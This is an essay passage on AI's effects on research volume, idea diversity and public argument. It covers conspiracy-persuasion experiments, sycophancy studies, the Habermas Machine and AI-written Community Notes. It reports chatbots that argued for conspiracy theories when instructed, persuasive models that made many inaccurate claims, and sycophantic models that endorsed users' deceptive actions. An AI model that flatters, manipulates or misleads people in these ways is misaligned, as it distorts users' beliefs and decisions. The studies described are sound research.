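Scientific review depends on people's time, much of it unpaid. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Since October it has temporarily limited each author to two submissions a month while it improves its procedures. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it (The Insider, 2026). A prolific team could therefore submit more papers by taking turns to upload them.

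arXiv also suspends authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted AI output without checking it, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) like the rule but doubt that arXiv can enforce it on this scale.

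Funders have a similar problem. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its latest starting grants, 60% more than the year before. It expects to fund 4.8% of them, according to Times Higher Education's *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications* (2026). Mari Moora, a former ERC panel member, blames AI for much of the increase and says that average quality hasn't risen with it. But ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, which quotes her, adds that the ERC also opened the grants to more researchers, so AI's share of the increase is unclear.

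Some funders now limit the number of applications they accept. The US National Institutes of Health accepts at most six a year from each lead investigator and may suspend or end a grant if it later detects that AI wrote the application, according to UMass Lowell's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. The British funder UKRI is making more use of interviews and of "distributed peer review", in which applicants assess one another's proposals. It will also run an AI system on past applications and compare the results with the human decisions. Agreement would show that AI can reproduce a panel's decisions, but not that either picks the best science.

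Overloaded peer review could narrow the range of research even if AI-written papers were as varied as any others. When a panel funds only one application in twenty, a single doubtful reviewer can block an unusual proposal. Applicants know this, so some will propose safer projects.

### Why a field needs alternatives

Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment for the same disease. The most promising approach has a 40% chance of working, and nine others have a 15% chance each. A good AI adviser tells every laboratory to pursue the most promising one. If it fails, it fails for all ten, so the chance of finding a treatment is 40%. If each laboratory takes a different approach instead, the chance that at least one works is 86%. Patients are then more than twice as likely to get a treatment, although nine of the laboratories have accepted worse odds.

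The calculation assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently and that one laboratory is enough to make an approach work. If the best approach needed all ten laboratories, spreading them out would be a mistake. Variety is therefore most valuable early on, when nobody knows which approach is right and trying one takes few resources. Hao and colleagues compare scientists who crowd into one approach to climbers who all take the same route up a popular mountain and never look for a higher one.

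By the late 1990s, many researchers had lost interest in neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, but a few groups kept working on them. When a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, some researchers already knew how to build on it. An adviser who summarised expert opinion in 2000 would probably have advised them to work on something else.

### The case for more uniformity

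Scientists can check one another's work because they share units, statistical methods and, mostly, a language. arXiv now requires an English version of every paper, partly because its moderators can't judge papers they can't read. Physics Today reports that the rule drew record opposition. A physicist who writes in Vietnamese might once have had to pay a translator, but AI can now give her a decent English draft in minutes.

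Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among authors who probably weren't native English speakers. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions produced 43% to 89% more papers after adopting AI, depending on the preprint server. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries produced 24% to 46% more. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern makes sense, because AI saves more time for people who find it harder to write in English.

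If some of these authors study crops or diseases that researchers in Boston ignore, science will gain a wider range of topics, which would outweigh its prose becoming more uniform. Similarly, the weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's study produced stories that readers enjoyed more, and a culture benefits when more people can tell a decent story.

Variety in people's ideas matters much more than variety in their writing styles. Embeddings mix the two, which is the main weakness of the research on homogenisation. A hundred papers in the same bland English would do little harm if each addressed a different question, but if they all addressed the same one, the other questions might go unanswered, however stylish the writing.

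### A fashion or a lasting change?

People copied one another long before AI. English poets wrote large numbers of sonnets in the 1590s, and publishers put out many vampire romances in the late 2000s. Such fashions end when readers get bored and a writer who does something different stands out. The same correction may happen in AI-assisted fiction, because an unusual story becomes more valuable when most stories are alike. It should be weaker for grant applications and school essays, where readers often reward what they expect to see.

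Model collapse and the habits people pick up from AI could both make this narrowing last longer than earlier fashions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which people's work remained homogenised after they lost access to AI. If the effect continued for years after the experiment, it would be strong evidence of a lasting change.

To look for a lasting decline in the variety of ideas, researchers could study essays that students write by hand in supervised exams. Each year, readers would sort a few thousand answers to an open question by their main idea. If the number of different ideas kept falling through several generations of AI models and the rare ideas didn't return, that would indicate a lasting decline. In a passing fashion, the most popular ideas would change every few years while the number of different ideas stayed about the same. For science,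 researchers could count how many new topics grow from a handful of papers into a field each decade.

The comparison needs writing that is certainly human, which is getting harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three requests from the Hivemind study, but left the answers out of their results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

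## Public argument: persuasion, deliberation and fact-checking

A society needs plenty of ideas and a way to choose among them. In politics, people choose mostly by arguing, and AI can now argue with each person separately, cheaply and for as long as they like. In experiments, it has been about as successful at talking people into false beliefs as out of them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

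Many psychologists thought that evidence could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories, because people held them to satisfy needs such as feeling in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had rarely seen evidence that addressed their own reasons. For example, a general leaflet won't answer someone who doubts the official account of the September 11 attacks because burning jet fuel can't melt steel.

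The American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received what they had written, along with instructions to change their minds. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with it, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. In the figures first published, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

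In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers that the paper's analysis had not applied the screening rules consistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September the three researchers added corrected data to their archive, *Data from*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who was not part of the team, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

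Old conspiracy theories are easier to answer because people have collected counter-evidence for decades. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a test of a chatbot on conspiracy beliefs about two recent events, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Among 1,514 people who held such beliefs, talking with the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points, at least five times the effect of a fact sheet. When there was little evidence to cite, the chatbot warned against jumping to conclusions.

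### The same skill in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments in which the chatbot sometimes argued for the conspiracy theory. The 3,996 participants chose theories they were unsure about. With a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary GPT-4o was nearly as effective in both directions. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

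In these two experiments, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it less adversarial. Its task was socially easier because it was supporting a claim they half believed.

Some results suggest that the truth has an advantage. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, but only 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below its starting level. The researchers also asked people to write a social media post. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 points after the chatbot argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after it argued in favour, which could be chance. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

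Developers' choices also mattered a great deal. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. GPT-5.2, a newer model, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

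Accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot can mislead with true statements. For example, governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, and a chatbot that mentions this while discussing aircraft trails can make the chemtrail conspiracy theory seem more plausible. A fact-checker who reviewed each sentence might find little to correct.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

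Political questions are often about values as well as facts, so beliefs about them might be harder to shift. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, agreement moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. The study, which *Science* published, compared several ways to increase that effect:

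| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Automatic selection of the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal tailoring, which people have worried about most, increased persuasion the least. To select replies automatically, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small, free model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a government couldn't keep persuasive AI away from fringe groups just by controlling the largest models.

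Chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive but less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots moved people by an estimated 15.9 points and made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. One model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves probably weren't what persuaded people. It is more likely that accuracy fell because a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

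People can't match this volume. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. Coaching them against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

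Participants in that study could hardly tell when their partner was misleading them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that if readers know a machine can make a convincing case for anything, even a good argument gives them less reason to believe its conclusion, including when the conclusion is true.

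### Why people like assistants that agree with them

In most conversations with AI, nobody has told it to persuade, and the usual distortion is sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, note that by OpenAI's account the model had also validated users in ways that could reinforce their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. They trace the problem to training. In many conversations nobody knows the right answer, so developers reward the replies that people find helpful, and people find it helpful when the model agrees with them.

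Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

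Steve Rathje and colleagues found much the same in politics that year. Chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed made them less so. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and thought they were unbiased, but thought the ones that disagreed with them were biased.

That last finding makes it hard for competition to fix the problem. To someone who is sure that rent control works, an assistant that agrees seems well informed, and one that lists the studies against it seems biased. A customer who wants an unbiased assistant may therefore pick the more sycophantic one. Memory could make this worse, since an assistant that remembers a user's opinions can adapt to them from the start of a conversation. But people accept disagreement at least sometimes. The conspiracy believers in the 2024 study changed their minds when a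 chatbot that researchers had told to disagree with them gave them evidence against their beliefs.

### Beliefs that rest on an assistant's word

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a kind of cognitive offloading in which people hand over to an AI the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. The paper sets three conditions: the person holds the belief because of what the AI wrote, reasons or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it afterwards.

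In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as one of its well-off customers, although she would have chosen a cheaper shop based on her own values. Asking only for the opening hours would have been ordinary offloading. In politics, a resident might ask an AI whether the council wastes money, accept the answer, vote on it, and then read each new story about the council in that light. Because beliefs are connected, changing a central one can shift many others.

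The paper defines the idea but doesn't measure how often it happens. People have always taken beliefs from priests, doctors and newspapers, and hardly anyone could prove for themselves that vaccines work. Guingrich and colleagues reply that AI generates or frames claims people wouldn't have reached alone, but a newspaper editorial does that too. They are more convincing when they argue that so many people use the same few assistants that one update could move the beliefs of all those people in the same direction at once.

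Their third condition may also be hard to meet after a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Lasting belief offloading would probably require someone to return to the assistant repeatedly or, like the shopper, to form a habit based on its advice.

### The Habermas Machine

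An AI can also help a group reason without taking a side. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who grounded democratic legitimacy in open discussion among equals. It works in a cycle:

1. About five people privately write their views on a question, such as whether voting should be compulsory.
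2. A language model drafts several statements that try to express what the group could agree on.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election selects the ones with the broadest support.
4. The participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system redrafts the statement in response, and the participants choose again.

The research involved more than 5,000 people in Britain, who preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The final statements followed the majority's position but gave considerable weight to the dissenters' criticisms. The results held up in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

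The human mediators were other participants, who were offered a bonus for doing well, so the experiment didn't test the system against professionals. The system could be useful even if it is no better than they are, because it could serve thousands of groups in one evening. For the council with the old bridge, it would probably have found that everybody wanted to keep the school bus. It wouldn't have found the error in the steel price, because it doesn't check facts, and five people with the same misconception can agree on a well-written statement that is wrong. Participants in the experiment also had little to lose by compromising, whereas a shopkeeper whose street will close for two years might be less willing.

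Because people write down their views before they see anyone else's, the group also keeps the independence that the council's analysts lost.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

If Community Notes chose its corrections to posts on X by an ordinary majority vote, the larger political camp would always win. X avoids this with a *bridging algorithm*, which at its core tries to predict each rating with a simple formula:

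rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, f_u is the rater's position on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings, and f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. The remaining term, i_n, is how helpful the note is to people on either side. X shows a note if i_n is high enough.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, with 90 raters on one side (f_u = 1) and 10 on the other (f_u = −1), leaving out μ and i_u. All 90 find the first note helpful and none of the 10 do. The formula fits these ratings with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. On each side, 70% find the second note helpful, so its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.7. The second note has the higher helpfulness score, although 90 people found the first helpful and only 70 found the second helpful.

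*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI should write notes while people remained the only judges of them, and X now works this way. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI writer on the site:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Neither | 85.8% | 77.9% |

The AI's notes had about the same average helpfulness score as human ones. They did worse on the first measure at least partly because of when the AI submitted them, which meant fewer people rated them, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. Even so, the AI's notes had a higher success rate than those of about 85% of human writers, most of whom rarely succeed.

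AI has since taken over much of the writing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (September 2026) cites an Indicator article whose headline credits eight AI bots with half of X's Community Notes. The paper reports that AI has made notes faster, saved raters' effort and increased the number of helpful notes that X shows widely. Because the paper evaluates the system it presents, independent confirmation would be valuable. Speed matters because posts get most of their views early. If a post gets half of its remaining views every six hours, a note that appears after twelve hours misses 75% of the views, while one that appears after three hours misses 29%.

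*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies notes that AI revises after contributors comment on them, much as the Habermas Machine redrafts its statements. Such revision could improve notes that start out nearly right.

Agreement across political camps is only a rough sign of accuracy. Both sides can be wrong, and a correct note about a bitterly disputed post may never win enough support to appear. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's existing beliefs biased their reactions to an automated fact-checker. Raters' time is also limited, so if AI produced ten times as many notes, each would get less attention unless more people became raters. The system would lose most of its value if raters began asking an AI how to vote, because it depends on raters who disagree for their own reasons.

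### Floods of comments and decisions that are hard to challenge

Public bodies invite comments on the assumption that writing them takes effort. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that this effort keeps submissions few enough for officials to read. Even without AI, activists flooded local offices with requests for records after the 2020 American election, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

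With AI, one person could send a council thousands of coherent letters, each different. If staff can read 100 letters a day, 2,000 letters from residents would take them 20 working days. Another 50,000 from a single campaigner would take 500. The council could use AI to sort the letters, but then whose letters staff read would depend on the sorting program. The council could also charge a fee or require a complicated form, but either would deter residents with little money or time more than it would deter a lobbying firm.

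Identity checks would stop one person from posing as thousands, but they wouldn't make a well-argued letter a good sign of its author's effort again. AI has weakened that signal, as it has for polished scientific papers, although it also lets some residents who write badly explain a real problem for the first time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour panels of randomly chosen citizens and platforms like the one Taiwan used, where people vote on short statements and the software looks for consensus. Campaigners gain much less from sheer volume in either format, provided that the organisers can confirm that participants are real people.

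Shared models create a less visible problem. If most residents draft their comments with the same assistant, hundreds might describe the bridge as a traffic question, and few might mention that it is the only flat route for wheelchairs. The council could mistake the assistant's framing for public opinion. Rival newspapers can attack a misleading headline because everyone can see it, but critics can't see what an assistant writes in private chats. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their own views towards the model's.

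It becomes hard to see how authorities reach decisions when AI also helps to make them. A woman who loses her housing benefit may get a clear letter that doesn't reflect how the system reached its decision, and there may be too many such decisions for auditors to check. A government that buys a model also accepts the developer's rules about what the model may say and recommend, which voters never approved. These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and the draft's best-documented example of a flood predates the technology.

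### From paid volunteers to voters

The persuasion experiments paid people to have a political conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the 2026 study. Few voters would choose to spend that long with a campaign's chatbot, and many who did would already support the campaign.

Suppose a party invites a million voters to chat and 1% of them finish the conversation. If the conversation moves each of those voters 13 points on the 100-point scale, average opinion among the million moves 0.13 points. If the effect then fades to 2 points over the following months, the average shift is 0.02 points. A shift this small could decide an extremely close election, but only if the conversations happened shortly before the vote and the other party did nothing similar.

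*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional campaigning. It concludes that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because campaigns found it much harder to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot than to reach them by traditional methods. Cheaper AI wouldn't remove that obstacle.

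AI might reach voters through text messages. American campaigns already send billions of them each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns now let AI hold the conversation. In one of their experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. So AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, at least when the stakes are small. When participants received another bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraiser conversations had a detectable effect on what they gave.

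Competing messages will cancel out some of the influence, as they do in advertising. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that people might be more likely to pass on the more accurate side's claims. But opponents can't reply inside a private conversation with a general-purpose assistant. A slight political lean in such an assistant could keep appearing in its answers for years without anyone asking for it. Nobody knows whether these small effects add up, fade between conversations or make people suspicious.

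### Who pays for which kind of chatbot

A campaign wants votes, and accuracy helps it win them only if somebody catches the falsehoods. If its staff test different instructions for a chatbot and keep whichever version shifts opinion most, they may end up with one that makes more false claims, even if nobody asked for that. An honest campaign would have to check accuracy separately and accept a less persuasive chatbot if accuracy and persuasiveness conflicted.

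Companies that sell assistants want customers to return, which favours sycophancy, but they also have reasons to resist it. A hospital or law firm loses money when its assistant confirms a mistake, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o because it embarrassed the company. Customers therefore pay for accuracy at work, where mistakes are expensive and sometimes visible. Fewer will pay for it in casual conversation about politics, because a voter who is wrong about immigration may never notice any consequences.

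Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to offer the chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories, and believers are unlikely to look for it. A health service might pay for one that answers questions about vaccines, and a general assistant could argue against conspiracy theories whenever users bring them up. The Habermas Machine needs a public body that wants to hear what residents agree on, even when this limits what its leaders can do. Community Notes has spread further because it costs a platform little and volunteers do the judging, though X could end it or change the rules at any time.

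Even if every party had equal access to the leading models, their developers would still have the power to decide which positions the models will argue for. GPT-5.2 shows that a company can make a capable model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories. A company could also make a model refuse to argue for positions that would hurt the company. The public honesty tests that Forethought wants could check for both kinds of refusal before each election. Testers could ask every major assistant to argue for the same hundred false claims, and for and against the same hundred policies, including some that would hurt its developer.

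Such tests wouldn't stop a campaign from training a small open model to mislead people. But the campaign would still have to find voters willing to talk to that model, whereas voters already talk to the big assistants.
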